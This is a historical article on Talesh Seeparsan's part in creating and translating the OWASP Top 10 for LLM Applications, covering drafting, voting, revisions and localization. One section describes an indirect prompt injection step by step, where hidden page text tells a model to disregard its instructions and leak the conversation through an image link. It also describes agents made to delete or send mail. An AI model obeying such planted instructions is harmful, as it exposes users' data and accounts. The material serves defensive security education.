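# Talesh Seeparsan's role in building the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications

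## Seeparsan's background and the risks the list covers

Talesh Seeparsan is a Vancouver specialist in online shop security and the founder of the firm Bit79. He volunteers on the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, a ranked list of ten security risks in software built on large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He is credited in the 2023 edition, and his best-documented role is localization lead, which involves organising and checking the list's translations. The project's records do not list him as the lead for any single entry.

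### OWASP and its web Top 10

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a nonprofit whose volunteers write free guidance on software security. Its best-known work is a Top 10 for web applications, now more than twenty years old. The current edition dates from 2025 and replaces the 2021 list, according to WatchGuard's podcast episode *OWASP Top 10 2025 Edition*. Developers use the web list as a shared starting point. IEEE's talk announcement *Securing the LLM Stack* mentions design reviews, secure-coding standards and threat models (written accounts of who might attack a system and how).

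OWASP is not a regulator and cannot make anyone comply with its lists. Technology Tales, a personal blog, warns that organisations often mistake the web Top 10 for a checklist that certifies an application as secure, when its purpose is to raise awareness of the most common kinds of risk. The same caution applies to the LLM list, which also covers only ten kinds of risk.

In the introduction to version 1.1, the corrected edition of 16 October 2023, OWASP (2023) explained that software built on language models needed its own list because businesses had rushed to build on LLMs after the chatbots of late 2022 and security practice had not kept up. Developers who did not know the risks had only scattered material to learn from. The volunteers wrote the list for those developers, and for data scientists and security staff.

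There is also a technical reason. In SQL injection, a familiar attack on websites, somebody types database commands into a form and the site runs them. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the user's data to the database separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. Language models have no equivalent defence because they receive instructions and outside material as one run of text. OWASP concluded that "there is no fool-proof prevention within the LLM".

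Much of the list will look familiar to web developers. SC Magazine's *Inside the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, which introduces an interview with contributor Sandy Dunn, attributes this to LLMs still being software. Steve Wilson, the project's lead, recalls in O'Reilly's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* that he modeled a first draft on entries from the web list. The volunteers said they aimed to work out how known weaknesses behave differently in LLM applications and how the usual fixes have to change.

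### One attack, step by step

Version 1.1 of the list describes several variants of an attack on assistants that summarise web pages. In one variant, the attacker obtains a user's private conversation.

The attacker starts by putting text on a web page. The text instructs a model to disregard its earlier instructions and add an image to its reply, using a web address that contains a summary of the conversation so far. The text can be hidden from human visitors, for example as white letters on a white background, as long as the software extracts it and passes it to the model.

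A user now asks the assistant to summarise the page. The application combines the developer's standing instructions (the "system prompt"), the conversation and the text of the page into one prompt and sends it to the model. Nothing in that prompt reliably separates material to summarise from instructions to follow. The model returns a summary and, following the planted instructions, an image link.

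At this point the attacker still has nothing, because the reply is only text. The leak happens when the application displays the reply and turns the link into an image. The user's browser then requests that image from the attacker's server, and the address in the request contains the conversation. The user sees a normal summary, perhaps with a broken image next to it.

The volunteers ranked prompt injection first in 2023. In this attack, someone uses crafted input to make a model carry out the attacker's intentions. In a direct injection, which version 1.1 equates with "jailbreaking", the attacker is the user and types the instruction into the application. In an indirect injection, the instruction arrives in outside material such as a web page or a file, and the user is the victim. OWASP calls the model a "confused deputy", an older security term for a program with legitimate access that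 an outsider manipulates into using that access on the outsider's behalf.

The example also involved insecure output handling, which ranked second in the 2023 list and means passing a model's output to other components without enough validation or sanitisation. Anyone who controls the prompt can largely control the output, so an application that doesn't check the output properly gives that person indirect access to those components. Here, the display code loaded an image from an address that nobody had approved. If it had refused such images, the conversation would have stayed private even though the injection had worked.

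The same entry also covers more direct cases. An application may pass model output straight to a system shell, so that an attacker's text runs as a command on the server. It may let a model write database queries from chat messages and run them without checking them, so that a user could delete every table just by asking. Or it may display JavaScript that a model has generated, which the victim's browser then runs, an attack known as cross-site scripting (XSS).

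Excessive agency, eighth on the 2023 list, requires an assistant that can do more than summarise. If the assistant has a plugin (an add-on through which the model can operate another program) connected to the user's mailbox, the hidden text on the page can instruct the model to delete the user's emails, and the plugin will do it. OWASP defines excessive agency as the weakness that lets damaging actions follow from unexpected or ambiguous model output, whatever caused that output. The cause could be an attacker, a badly written prompt, an invented fact or a model that is not very good.

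Version 1.1 attributes the problem to too much functionality, too many permissions or too much autonomy, and gives the example of an email assistant. The assistant only has to summarise incoming mail, but the developer picks a plugin that can also send mail. A malicious message then makes the assistant send spam from the user's account. The developer could have prevented this by choosing a plugin that only reads mail, signing in to the mail service with read-only rights, or making the user press "send" on every draft. A cap on the number of messages per hour would have limited the spam but not prevented the attack.

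These last two weaknesses are numbered separately but can overlap, since a command to a plugin is itself model output. The volunteers distinguished them by whether the design checked the model's output too little or gave the model too much power. A developer who finds both in one product will probably have to fix both.

None of the repairs to the email assistant involves changing the model, and the advice on prompt injection is similar. Developers should give the model the least access it needs, ask a person to approve privileged actions, mark outside content as untrusted and treat the model itself as an untrusted user. Version 1.1 also recommends that someone periodically review inputs and outputs, but says that this detects weaknesses and does not mitigate them. Some entries concern the model directly, including training data poisoning (tampering with the material a model learns from) and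 model theft. But most of the list still applies to a team that buys access to someone else's model and cannot alter it.

These three risks have stayed on the list through every revision. OWASP promised periodic updates after version 1.1 and now presents a 2026 edition as the latest. In that edition, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, prompt injection is still first, excessive agency has risen to third, and insecure output handling, renamed "improper output handling", has dropped to tenth.

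### Seeparsan's work in e-commerce security

In one of the prompt injection examples in version 1.1, a user enables a plugin linked to an e-commerce site and visits a web page containing a rogue instruction, which causes the plugin to make purchases the user never authorised. The credits list names and employers without matching people to passages, so it is unclear who wrote the example, though its subject is close to the field in which Seeparsan had made his career.

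That career centred on Magento, a widely used program for running online shops. Adobe bought it in 2018 and sells a commercial version called Adobe Commerce. Merchants add features to Magento through extensions, many of them from outside developers, and a flaw in one extension can expose the whole shop. In 2017, Seeparsan gave Magento developers a talk on secure extensions. It covered both code and architecture, and he advised teams to automate their security checks in a way that would not slow them down.

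Extensions were still a security concern two years later. In announcing a panel on security, Magento (2019) observed that agencies and merchants often found outside extension developers less careful than the core product team. The panel, led by Kalpesh Mehta and Pablo Benitez, was to discuss automated code checking, security questions in developer exams, and how researchers who find a vulnerability in a shop can reach the right person there. Magento thanked Seeparsan and Kristof Ringleff for their experience of extension security from earlier "Dev Exchange" sessions. This indicates that Seeparsan was involved in these discussions before 2019, but not that the panel's proposals were his.

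The fullest document from this period is the *magento security checklist*, which Seeparsan hosts on GitHub. It lists what to check before a Magento 2 shop opens, and its introduction compares it to a pilot's pre-flight check, for people who have spent months rushing to finish features. Most of the items are questions, such as whether the server validates all inputs, whether the code uses functions like `eval` or `shell_exec`, which run text as a program, and whether anybody has audited the extensions. Others concern people and routine, including whether administrators use two-factor login, whether staff have access only to what they need, whether somebody has regular time to read the logs, and whether the shop has rehearsed its response to a break-in.

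Several of these questions correspond to risks in the LLM list. The checklist's warning about `eval` matches a case under insecure output handling, where an application passes model output to that function. The checklist also requires developers to escape all output to the screen (convert it so that a browser displays it rather than running it), which is the standard defense against the JavaScript attack described above. Restricting each person to the resources they need is the principle behind the remedies for excessive agency. The overlap shows that a Magento security specialist in 2023 already knew a good part of the material. It is not evidence that Seeparsan wrote those entries, because any experienced web security person would have known these common principles.

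The checklist is also "community sourced", not Seeparsan's work alone, and its flaws reflect that. Several links to tutorials are still placeholders, and one recommended PHP setting is misspelt as `session.cookie_httpsonly` instead of `session.cookie_httponly`, so a shop owner who copied the line would not get the protection. The checklist's reach was respectable for a niche subject. The directory entry *magento-security-checklist* on awesome.facts.dev records 131 stars, which are roughly bookmarks, and 21 copies made by other users. The programmer Alan Storm recommended the checklist in a short post, *open source magento 2 security checklist*, which describes Seeparsan as a "security stalwart" and the list of things that shops and their suppliers probably neglect as "pretty bonkers" in length. Seeparsan's GitHub profile features the checklist alongside the OWASP project.

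Seeparsan also helped create a security course for developers on Adobe's platform. Infosecurity Magazine's profile page, *Talesh Seeparsan*, describes him as "one of the architects" of the Adobe Commerce Security Training course, and a biographical note for a 2025 podcast credits him with developing application security training for Adobe. Neither gives a date, a syllabus or the names of the other architects, so it is unclear how much of the work was his.

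Infosecurity Magazine's profile describes Seeparsan as "a recognized authority in eCommerce Application Security" who took on the job of "leading and inspiring an entire ecosystem" towards safer systems. The profile is unsigned and reads like a speaker's biography, so its praise deserves some skepticism. A directory of Magento security resources at Ecosyste.ms provides more modest support. It lists only three independent consultants: Seeparsan, Steve Perry in Britain and Willem de Groot in the Netherlands.

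### Seeparsan on LLM security

Seeparsan discussed the LLM list on 8 January 2025 as the guest on the Security Repo Podcast episode *The Updated OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications and the AI landscape* (2025). According to the episode's description, he explained why he considers a specialised Top 10 for LLM vulnerabilities essential. He also talked about risks in the AI supply chain (the models, data and software components that a developer takes from others) and about system prompt leakage, in which an application reveals the developer's standing instructions. The conversation included practical advice for small companies on complying with AI rules, and ended with a discussion of collaboration and of scepticism about the security industry's norms.

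The description lists these subjects without giving the reasoning behind them, so readers can't tell from it which norms Seeparsan doubts or what he thinks a small company should do first. According to the accompanying biography, he has worked with the US Department of Defense and now advises companies that build applications on LLMs. The biography describes his guiding aim as "the safe, performant adoption of frontier AI".

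## How the 2023 list was made and Seeparsan's place in the team

Steve Wilson produced the first draft of the list in the spring of 2023, when he was chief product officer at Contrast Security. He had been collecting research papers and blog posts on LLM security and summarising them with ChatGPT. He then gave ChatGPT a few entries from OWASP's web list and asked it for a Top 10 for LLMs in a similar format. In his O'Reilly book he calls the result "primarily machine generated".

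Wilson sent the draft to Jeff Williams, who had written the first OWASP Top 10 in 2001, to ask whether the idea was new and worth pursuing. He did not mention ChatGPT. Williams encouraged him, but he was Contrast Security's chief technology officer, so this was hardly an outside review. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means for the Future*, Wilson wrote this draft, version 0.1, alone over one weekend, and OWASP approved the project in May.

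### From version 0.1 to version 1.0

ReversingLabs, a software security company, published the ten entries of the first draft. Several could apply to any web server: unauthorized code execution, insufficient access controls, improper error handling, and server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send requests for them. Others were specific to AI, such as prompt injection, training data poisoning, overreliance on a model's answers, and "inadequate AI alignment", meaning a model whose behaviour does not match its intended use.

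Wilson had expected 10 or 15 people to be interested. By the time he spoke to ReversingLabs, 260 had signed up, and the group had agreed on an eight-week plan to release a first version. Wilson put speed first. He expected that getting more than 200 experts from different fields to agree on ten risks would be one of the hardest parts.

Version 0.5 was the group's first joint draft. In its introduction, OWASP (2023) counted more than 370 members, over 100 of them active contributors. The group had kept and improved half of Wilson's entries and replaced the rest, according to OWASP's release announcement.

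Version 0.5 was released on 1 July 2023. Every entry carries the line "First Published: July 1st, 2023", and the reference lists include a research paper and a Business Insider article from June. According to the announcement, the release came five weeks after the project's launch, which fits a launch in late May. Trend Micro's *What are the OWASP Top 10 risks for LLMs?* incorrectly dates the version to May 2023.

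The volunteers had clearly worked fast. They misspelt "poisoning" in the heading of the entry on training data, and in the same entry they referred readers to "Inadequate Sandboxing", one of Wilson's original entries, which the group had just dropped.

Version 0.9 followed later in July as a release candidate, the last draft open to outside comment before the official edition. By then OWASP (2023) counted over 440 members and more than 125 active contributors. Version 1.0 came out on 1 August, a little over nine weeks after a late-May launch and slightly past the group's eight-week target. For that edition OWASP (2023) reported nearly 500 experts and over 125 active contributors, figures it repeated in version 1.1. The larger number probably counts everyone who joined, of whom only about a quarter contributed actively.

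### Proposals, votes and sub-teams

The volunteers spent a month suggesting possible vulnerabilities, and members wrote up 43 of them as distinct threats. The group then cut these to ten in several rounds of voting. Most of the voting must have happened in June, because version 0.5 already had ten entries. Infosecurity Magazine reported "over 45" proposals, perhaps because it included ideas that nobody wrote up, but OWASP gave 43 in both versions 1.0 and 1.1.

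Each proposal seems to have had a named author, at least in the working files. Version 0.5 links to one proposal, a GitHub file on insecure plugins with John Sotiropoulos's name in its title. Sotiropoulos was a security architect at the British software company Kainos and belonged to the core team. The published editions don't put names on individual entries.

A sub-team then examined each remaining entry, along with its examples, preventive measures, attack scenarios and references. OWASP said each sub-team had at least 12 experts. Ten sub-teams of that size have at least 120 places, and the project had about 125 active contributors, so either nearly everyone served on a sub-team or many people served on several. Finally, the group invited public comments on both drafts.

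OWASP published much less about the voting. The 2023 editions do not give the number of rounds, who could vote, how many people did, or how many votes any entry received. Readers therefore cannot tell by how much prompt injection won first place or the eleventh entry missed the list. The editions also contain no scoring formula that would explain the order.

The closest thing to a published criterion is Sotiropoulos's account in Infosecurity Magazine. He said the team considered how sophisticated a vulnerability was and how relevant it was to the way people use LLMs. Prompt injection came first because developers face it whatever model they choose and however they use it. Insecure plugin design came seventh because it only arises in applications with plugins.

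That reasoning works for those two entries but not for the whole list. Overreliance is possible with any model and needs no plugin, yet it came ninth. The final order probably reflects what many voters thought important, for differing reasons, and Sotiropoulos's explanation may be a summary made afterwards. Critics later objected that the list relied on votes instead of data on real incidents. Wilson had already told ReversingLabs that he expected later editions to draw more on actual breaches, as other OWASP lists did.

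### What changed between versions 0.5 and 1.1

The ten entries changed less between July and October than they had between Wilson's draft and version 0.5. Seven of the ten risks kept the same rank.

| Rank | Version 0.5 (1 July 2023) | Version 1.1 (16 October 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt Injection | Prompt Injection |
| 2 | Insecure Output Handling | Insecure Output Handling |
| 3 | Training Data Poisoning | Training Data Poisoning |
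| 4 | Denial of Service | Model Denial of Service |
| 5 | Supply Chain | Supply Chain Vulnerabilities |
| 6 | Permission Issues | Sensitive Information Disclosure |
| 7 | Data Leakage | Insecure Plugin Design |
| 8 | Excessive Agency | Excessive Agency |
| 9 | Overreliance | Overreliance |
| 10 | Insecure Plugins | Model Theft |

All the substantive changes in this table date from version 0.9. OWASP explained there that it had merged two entries after expert feedback and added one that had just missed version 0.5. It did not name the entries, but the two lists leave little doubt that Permission Issues and Insecure Plugins were merged into Insecure Plugin Design, and that Model Theft was added.

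Permission Issues covered applications that do not track what each plugin is authorised to do. In one of its scenarios, planted text makes an email plugin send the user's inbox to an attacker's web address. One suggested remedy was to track which plugins had supplied text to the prompt and run the next plugin with only the permissions of the least authorised of them.

Insecure Plugins had covered plugins that accept free text where they should accept only specific values. In its example, a weather service, the developer gives the model the first part of a web address and lets it add the user's query. A malicious user gets the model to build an address that points to the user's own server instead. The plugin contacts that server, which reveals the plugin's IP address and lets the attacker feed text back to the model.

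In version 1.1, OWASP summarised Insecure Plugin Design as insecure inputs and insufficient access control, combining the two old entries. Permission Issues therefore lost its separate entry, but the list still covered its subject. The merger also moved data leakage, renamed Sensitive Information Disclosure, up from seventh to sixth.

Model Theft covers the copying of a company's private model. A thief may break into where the model is stored, or an insider may leak it. An attacker can also send the model many questions and train an imitation on the answers. The volunteers noted that imitating a model this way yields only a partial copy, and that some of the answers will be nonsense.

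The sub-teams also rewrote entries whose titles stayed the same. Version 0.5's advice on prompt injection included filtering out malicious prompts with "robust input validation and sanitization", a standard recommendation in web security. By version 0.9 the volunteers had removed that recommendation and added a warning that no defence inside the model is fully reliable. This was probably the most important correction of the summer, because a developer who followed the July advice might have trusted a filter that an attacker could bypass by rewording the prompt.

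The volunteers also changed how they classified insecure output handling. They defined it as a type of prompt injection in versions 0.5 and 0.9, then as a separate weakness in version 1.0. The later definition makes better sense, since an application that runs a model's output unchecked is unsafe even if nobody has tampered with the prompt. In version 1.1 they also separated it from overreliance, a term they reserved for misplaced trust that an answer is accurate or appropriate.

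### The October correction

When version 1.0 came out, Wilson and Sotiropoulos told Infosecurity Magazine that they did not expect the ten entries to change, and that a light update would follow within days. The update did not come out until 16 October. Ads Dawson, then at the AI company Cohere, led its release.

The volunteers managed the corrections on GitHub, where the project keeps the plain-text Markdown files used to produce the published PDF. Anyone can open an "issue" there to report a problem, or submit a "pull request" to propose a change to the files, which a maintainer can accept or refuse. In its October newsletter, OWASP (2023) reported that the team had closed 55 issues and 17 pull requests for version 1.1. These figures can't be added together to count corrections, because one pull request can resolve several issues and a maintainer can close an issue without changing anything.

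Version 1.1 went somewhat beyond the fixes to typos, grammar and inconsistencies described in the newsletter. For example, the web-page attack scenario in version 1.0 had the model ask the user for sensitive information and leak it through "embedded JavaScript or Markdown", with no explanation of how. Version 1.1 specified an image link that leaks the user's conversation. The volunteers also expanded the entry on training data poisoning and added a diagram by Mike Finch showing how data moves through an LLM application and where each risk arises. Seeparsan later reported errors in version 1.1.

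### Seeparsan's place in the core team

OWASP first credited Seeparsan in July 2023, in version 0.9, which lists him with his firm, Bit79. He may have joined earlier. The version 0.5 credits don't include him, but they contain only about 60 names, and OWASP counted more than 100 active contributors at the time.

The example of unauthorised purchases through an e-commerce plugin was already in version 0.5, in almost the same words, so somebody other than Seeparsan probably wrote it.

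OWASP prints the names of core team members in blue. Extracting the text from the PDF removes the colour, but the order of the extracted names still gives some evidence of it. The links behind the names in version 1.1 are in alphabetical order by first name, with Seeparsan between Wilson and Vandana Verma Sehgal. In the extracted text, however, about twenty names appear in separate groups, one of which includes Seeparsan, Wilson and Will Chilcutt. The designer most likely formatted those names differently, as printing them in blue would require.

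Other sources support this reading. Wilson, Dawson, Sotiropoulos and Gavin Klondike are all in the separate groups, and The Application Security Podcast's *Steve Wilson and Gavin Klondike -- OWASP Top Ten for LLM Release* introduces Klondike as a core team member. The groups contain 14 names in versions 0.5 and 0.9, close to the 15 core members that Infosecurity Magazine reported in August.

OWASP's current leadership page, *Leadership & Contributors*, lists Seeparsan under "Initiative Leads and Core Team", with responsibility for "Localization and Language Translation". The page does not say when anyone joined, but given this listing and the 2023 credits, he was very likely a core member by 16 October 2023.

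He probably joined the core team between July and mid-October, within about three months of his first credit, since version 0.9 still has both him and Chilcutt in the ordinary alphabetical list. Version 1.0 would narrow the date further, but the text copy on the model-sharing site Hugging Face has neither the colour nor the separate groups.

Core team members did not necessarily write entries. Aubrey King, who is also listed in the separate groups, was the project's PR lead, according to SANS's *Aubrey King*, and Chilcutt wrote the October newsletter. Seeparsan's role was similar, since OWASP introduced him in another issue of the newsletter as the "new localization lead".

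Membership also did not bring much power. Under OWASP's current *Project Governance* rules, core members review contributions, take part in planning, approve changes to the rules and manage copyright, but have no significant authority over other volunteers. The arrangements in 2023 may have been looser.

### Who led the entries

An entry lead is the volunteer responsible for drafting and revising one of the ten entries. For 2023, OWASP named only one person with a similar title. Dawson signed the introduction to version 1.1 as "Vulnerability Entries Lead", which suggests oversight of all ten entries. The expanded entry on training data poisoning also links to a diagram in Dawson's own GitHub files.

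The role is better documented for the following year. OWASP's *V2 (2024) New Entry Submissions* (2024), a page from the project's wiki, describes entry leads as core team members assigned to particular entries. Each lead had to update the 2023 text with community suggestions, discussions in the entry's Slack channel, new research and industry examples. The organisers considered some of the existing titles nonsensical and asked leads to avoid words such as "insecure", so that each title would name an actual vulnerability. The project was behind schedule by then, and the leads had until 4 October 2024 to deliver.

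A table on the same page lists who was responsible for what. Rachel James had prompt injection, Ken Huang insecure output handling, Aruneesh Salhotra supply chain vulnerabilities, Andrew Smith excessive agency and Wilson overreliance. Dawson had sensitive information disclosure, data and model poisoning, and the entry on excessive use of resources. Sotiropoulos was to retire insecure plugin design. A second table covers candidates for new entries, with Krishna Sanka on retrieval-augmented generation (looking up documents for a model to use in its answer), Aditya Rana on system prompt leakage, Dawson on backdoor attacks and Sotiropoulos on insecure design.

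Seeparsan is in neither table. This is good evidence that he did not lead an entry in autumn 2024, when he was already in the core team from which the organisers chose the leads. The evidence is weaker for 2023, which has no comparable table. He could have served on one of that year's sub-teams, as most active contributors probably did.

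## Seeparsan's work on translations and errors, 2023 to 2025

Seeparsan took charge of translating the list around the end of September 2023, while the volunteers were still correcting the English text. In that month's newsletter, OWASP introduced him as localization lead and passed on his request for people who knew a language other than English to contact him on Slack, the project's chat service. The newsletter had nearly 170 subscribers and the project nearly 500 members, so most members would not have received the request by newsletter.

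Translators who started at once would have been working from a text that was about to change. OWASP expected to release version 1.1 in the first days of October and released it on October 16. Some basic wording was also unsettled. Jason Ross, the style lead, had just published a draft style guide and was asking members whether to call the ten entries "vulnerabilities" or "risks". Translators needed to know early because the word recurs throughout the list.

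### From Markdown files to a published translation

The fullest account of the translation work is a page on the project's GitHub wiki, which Seeparsan last edited on 13 July 2025. The page lists nine steps for translating the 2025 edition. The teams that translated version 1.1 may have worked differently.

A volunteer who wants to start a translation into a new language posts in the translation channel on Slack and tags Seeparsan. Seeparsan then creates a Slack channel for that language, a folder for its files and a branch (a separate line of work) in the project's GitHub repository. The folder is supposed to be named with a two-letter language code. OWASP has published both Simplified and Traditional Chinese translations, which a two-letter code can't distinguish, so the volunteers must have made at least one exception.

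The folder starts with a copy of the English Markdown files. Translators make their own copy of the repository, replace the English text with their translation and send the result back as pull requests. Each language can optionally have a lead who coordinates its translators. Seeparsan helps recruit translators and reviewers.

Independent reviewers then read each file. OWASP's accounts differ on whether they begin after the translators have finished the whole list or as soon as one file is complete. The second would probably work better, since a reviewer could object to a badly chosen term before the translators had used it in all ten entries. The reviewers are also the most likely to catch errors of meaning, such as a lost "not" or a word that is correct in ordinary speech but wrong in security.

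Next, Seeparsan checks the translation line by line before anyone merges it into the main files. OWASP doesn't specify which languages he reads. In a language he doesn't know, he could still spot a missing paragraph, a sentence left in English, broken formatting or a damaged web address, but he would have to rely on the reviewers for the meaning.

Before the volunteers generate a draft PDF, Seeparsan has to make sure that the PDF software can handle the language's characters. He also checks the draft, which can reveal faults that are invisible in the Markdown, such as characters missing from the font, awkward line breaks or a list that restarts its numbering. The volunteers then produce the final PDF, merge everything into the main branch and publicise the translation.

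Each language therefore needs Seeparsan at least three times: to set it up, approve the text and approve the draft PDF. OWASP mentions a "localizations team" on the page but names no other members and no deputy. With several languages in progress, as in the spring of 2025, that was a lot of checking for one volunteer, and a delay by him could have held up an otherwise finished translation.

### Two errors in the version 1.1 PDF

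On 3 January 2024, Seeparsan reported two differences between the published PDF of version 1.1 and its Markdown source. According to OWASP's list of open issues on GitHub, issue 258 concerns a bullet point in the Model Theft entry that appears only in the PDF. Issue 259 concerns the preventive measures in the Training Data Poisoning entry, which are numbered differently in the two versions. Both issues were still open in May 2024.

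The extra bullet may be the one about a central model registry, an inventory through which a company controls and records access to its models. The PDF lists this among its examples of model theft, although a registry is a way to prevent theft. The match is plausible but still a guess, because the title of issue 258 does not identify the bullet.

Such mismatches cause trouble for translators because they work from the Markdown, while most readers know the list from the PDF. If a team translates the Markdown faithfully, a reviewer who compares the result with the English PDF will find a bullet missing and wrongly report an omission. If the team follows the PDF instead, it adds a line that isn't in the source files and may copy a mistake into another language. The numbering also matters for citations, because a security team in São Paulo and one in London could both cite the fourth measure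 against data poisoning and mean different things.

Seeparsan probably found these errors while preparing the text for translators, which would have given him a reason to compare the two versions closely, though the issue titles don't include his reason. The errors are small, like the dead links in version 1.1 that another GitHub user, IvanKusturic, had reported a month earlier. The 2025 procedure should make such errors rarer, because software now generates each translated PDF from the files the translators edit.

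In May 2024 a user called phischde raised another problem, language-specific links to other OWASP resources. The wiki procedure doesn't cover whether translators should link to an English page that readers may not understand or look for a version in the readers' language, which may not exist or may be out of date.

### The published translations

OWASP published version 1.1 in at least five languages besides English, and the 2025 edition in at least ten, counting Simplified and Traditional Chinese as one.

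| Language | Version 1.1 | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 7 May 2024 | By April 2025, in Simplified and Traditional |
| Portuguese | May 2024 | By April 2025 |
| Hindi | May 2024 | Undated, probably June or July 2025 |
| German | Undated | By April 2025 |
| Italian | Undated | None listed |
| Spanish | None listed | By April 2025 |
| Russian | None listed | Undated, probably April to June 2025 |
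| Korean | None listed | 10 June 2025 |
| Greek | None listed | Undated, probably June or July 2025 |
| Japanese | None listed | 22 July 2025 |
| Vietnamese | None listed | Undated, probably after 22 July 2025 |

The version 1.1 dates show when OWASP put the files on its website, which may be well after the translators finished. The download page for the English text, OWASP's *LLM Top 10 for LLMs 2024* (2024), is dated 11 April 2024, almost six months after the English release. OWASP posted the Chinese translation less than four weeks later. The covers of the Hindi translation (OWASP, 2023) and the Portuguese translation (OWASP, 2023) have the English release date, so they don't show when the translators finished either. OWASP's *Resources Library* also lists German and Italian translations, without dates.

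The English text of the 2025 edition came out on 18 November 2024. The first firm date for its translations is April 2025, when OWASP (2025) announced five in its newsletter: Simplified Chinese, Traditional Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and German. OWASP (2025) posted the Japanese translation on 22 July.

The approximate dates in the table come from the order of the translations in OWASP's *Resources Library*, which seems to run from newest to oldest. Vietnamese is above Japanese, while Hindi and Greek are between Japanese and Korean. Russian is below Korean and directly above Portuguese, as it is in OWASP's *Whitepapers/Guides*. Since Russian was not among the five languages in the April newsletter, that translation most likely came out soon afterwards.

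Other people have translated the list outside this procedure. The GitHub user coky-t has published a Japanese translation of the 2025 edition, *OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications*, and describes it as unofficial. A Persian translation is complete, according to *TOP10 LLM 2025*, a project page on the online translation platform Transifex. OWASP doesn't list this translation, and there is no sign that it went through the GitHub steps or that Seeparsan checked it. Neither translator needed special permission, because OWASP releases the 2025 edition under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone translate and republish it, provided they credit the original, indicate their changes and use the same licence.

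OWASP seems to have published a download figure for only one language. An undated copy of the download page for the German version 1.1 shows 101 downloads. That count probably excludes copies that people got from GitHub or from colleagues, but it is still small for a free document in German, given the large software industry in German-speaking countries.

### The Korean translation

The Korean version of the 2025 edition is the best-documented example of the procedure, because both a draft and the final PDF are public. Youngjae Jeon led the translation, working with Jiyeon Sung and Hyunseok Song. In a note in the final PDF, which he signed as translation lead, Seeparsan explained that the translators had done the work themselves because the material was technical and critical (OWASP, 2025). This presumably means that they did not leave it to machine translation. He credited the three with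 deep technical knowledge of the original and the necessary fluency.

Even translating the titles required knowing what each entry was about. The translators kept "prompt injection" as an English loan phrase, written in Korean letters. For "excessive agency" they chose a phrase closer to "excessive delegation", and in the foreword they added the English term in brackets. They used the same Korean word, meaning "leak", for both "disclosure" in Sensitive Information Disclosure and "leakage" in System Prompt Leakage. None of these choices is plainly wrong.

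Where the English text cites another OWASP document, the Korean text often has a translated title followed by the English title, with a link to the English page.

OWASP (2025) dated the draft 24 March 2025 and marked every page "W.I.P.", for work in progress. The final PDF is dated 10 June. In between, the volunteers removed an appendix on application architecture and threat modelling from the contents and made small changes to the wording. They also fixed the line breaks, which had often split Korean words in the draft and now fall between words. A check of the draft PDF is meant to find such faults, since line breaks don't exist in the Markdown.

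Some errors remained after all the checks. A sentence in the foreword was missing its full stop in March and was still missing it in June. In the supply chain entry, vLLM, a program for running language models, is misspelled once as "vLMM" but spelled correctly a few pages later. The misspelling may come from the English text, in which case a reviewer comparing the two versions line by line would have found that they matched.

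The Hindi version 1.1 seems to credit its translators in the same way. Its opening pages link to the LinkedIn profiles of Wilson, Dawson, three other people and Seeparsan, in that order. These three are probably the translators, because the Korean PDF lists its three translators in the same position. The Hindi version also suggests that Seeparsan was already signing translations in 2024.

### Whether Seeparsan still holds the post

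Seeparsan is probably still localization lead in 2026, but the evidence is thin. OWASP's undated leadership page lists him as responsible for localization and translation. He is not among the seven workstream leads listed on the page for the Top 10 initiative, which already includes the 2026 edition. But that page doesn't mention localization, so his absence is weak evidence that he has left.

Seeparsan may not have had much to do recently. The same page shows the 2026 edition as the newest item, followed by the Vietnamese, Japanese, Hindi, Greek and Korean translations of the 2025 edition, but no translations of the 2026 edition. The last dated record of his work on translations is his July 2025 edit to the wiki.

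## The 2025 revision and the list's reception

By early 2024, when Seeparsan reported the two errors in version 1.1, Steve Wilson's team was already preparing the next major edition. The team called it version 2.0 for most of that year and released it as the 2025 edition. Wilson wanted data on real incidents to shape it, but the team did not find enough, and practitioners again decided the ranking by vote.

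### The survey and the search for data

Emmanuel Guilherme Junior ran the data gathering. CyberRisk Alliance's *Emmanuel Guilherme Junior* describes him as an IT auditor and a founding member of the project. In OWASP's *Data Gathering Methodology*, a wiki page from January 2024, he promised to prioritise vulnerabilities using real-world data, but he mostly described a literature review. A Python script sorted research papers by method, subject, region and period. Sorting papers this way can show which attacks researchers study, but not how often attackers use them. The page also wrongly expands LLM as "Language Learning Models".

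The team also surveyed practitioners about the current list and which new areas mattered most. Mello reported in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM 2.0*, an article for the security company ReversingLabs, that the survey received more than 100 responses. About three-quarters came from new participants or from followers who were becoming active. Zimbres (2024) linked to the data and a dashboard in *OWASP-Survey*, so outsiders could check the results. Data privacy was the leading concern. Respondents also wanted advice on safety and bias, which surprised Wilson because application security teams had not usually handled either.

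A survey of about 100 people who already follow a project is a reasonable way to find topics, but it gives little evidence of how often attacks happen. Wilson told Mello that better figures were hard to get because CVE, a public catalogue of known flaws in particular products that other OWASP lists draw on, had descriptions that suited LLM risks poorly. A website either lets strangers' text run as a database command or it doesn't, but every LLM takes in untrusted text, so the question is how vulnerable it is and in what ways. Wilson's team was working with MITRE, the nonprofit that runs CVE, on a standard way to record such cases.

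In *Call for Data! Contribute Now to the Top 10 for LLM 2.0*, Guilherme Junior (2024) then asked companies and researchers to send in their datasets between 20 May and 30 June. He supplied templates so the team could combine the files, and scheduled the analysis for July. When OWASP (2024) announced the finished edition, Wilson credited brainstorming, voting and feedback from professionals, but did not mention the datasets.

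### Two rounds of voting

OWASP opened the first vote on 16 June 2024, with 34 candidates compared with 43 proposals the year before. The data call didn't close for another two weeks, so its results can't have informed that vote. OWASP (2024) devoted the July newsletter to the outcome.

By October, 12 candidates remained, and OWASP (2024) asked newsletter readers to choose ten. This second vote could remove only two candidates, and most of the cuts had been made earlier. The ballot link was in the newsletter, so the voters were readers who chose to take part.

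The volunteers argued over the wording on Slack, and OWASP (2024) published some of the exchanges in November. Heather Lin wanted to distinguish prompt injection, which bypasses the controls set by an application's developer, from jailbreaking, which bypasses the model's own safety training. The final text treated jailbreaking as one form of prompt injection (OWASP, 2024). Version 1.1 had equated it with direct injection.

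Guilherme Junior's timetable had set the final release for 1 October. The edition came out on 18 November, seven weeks late.

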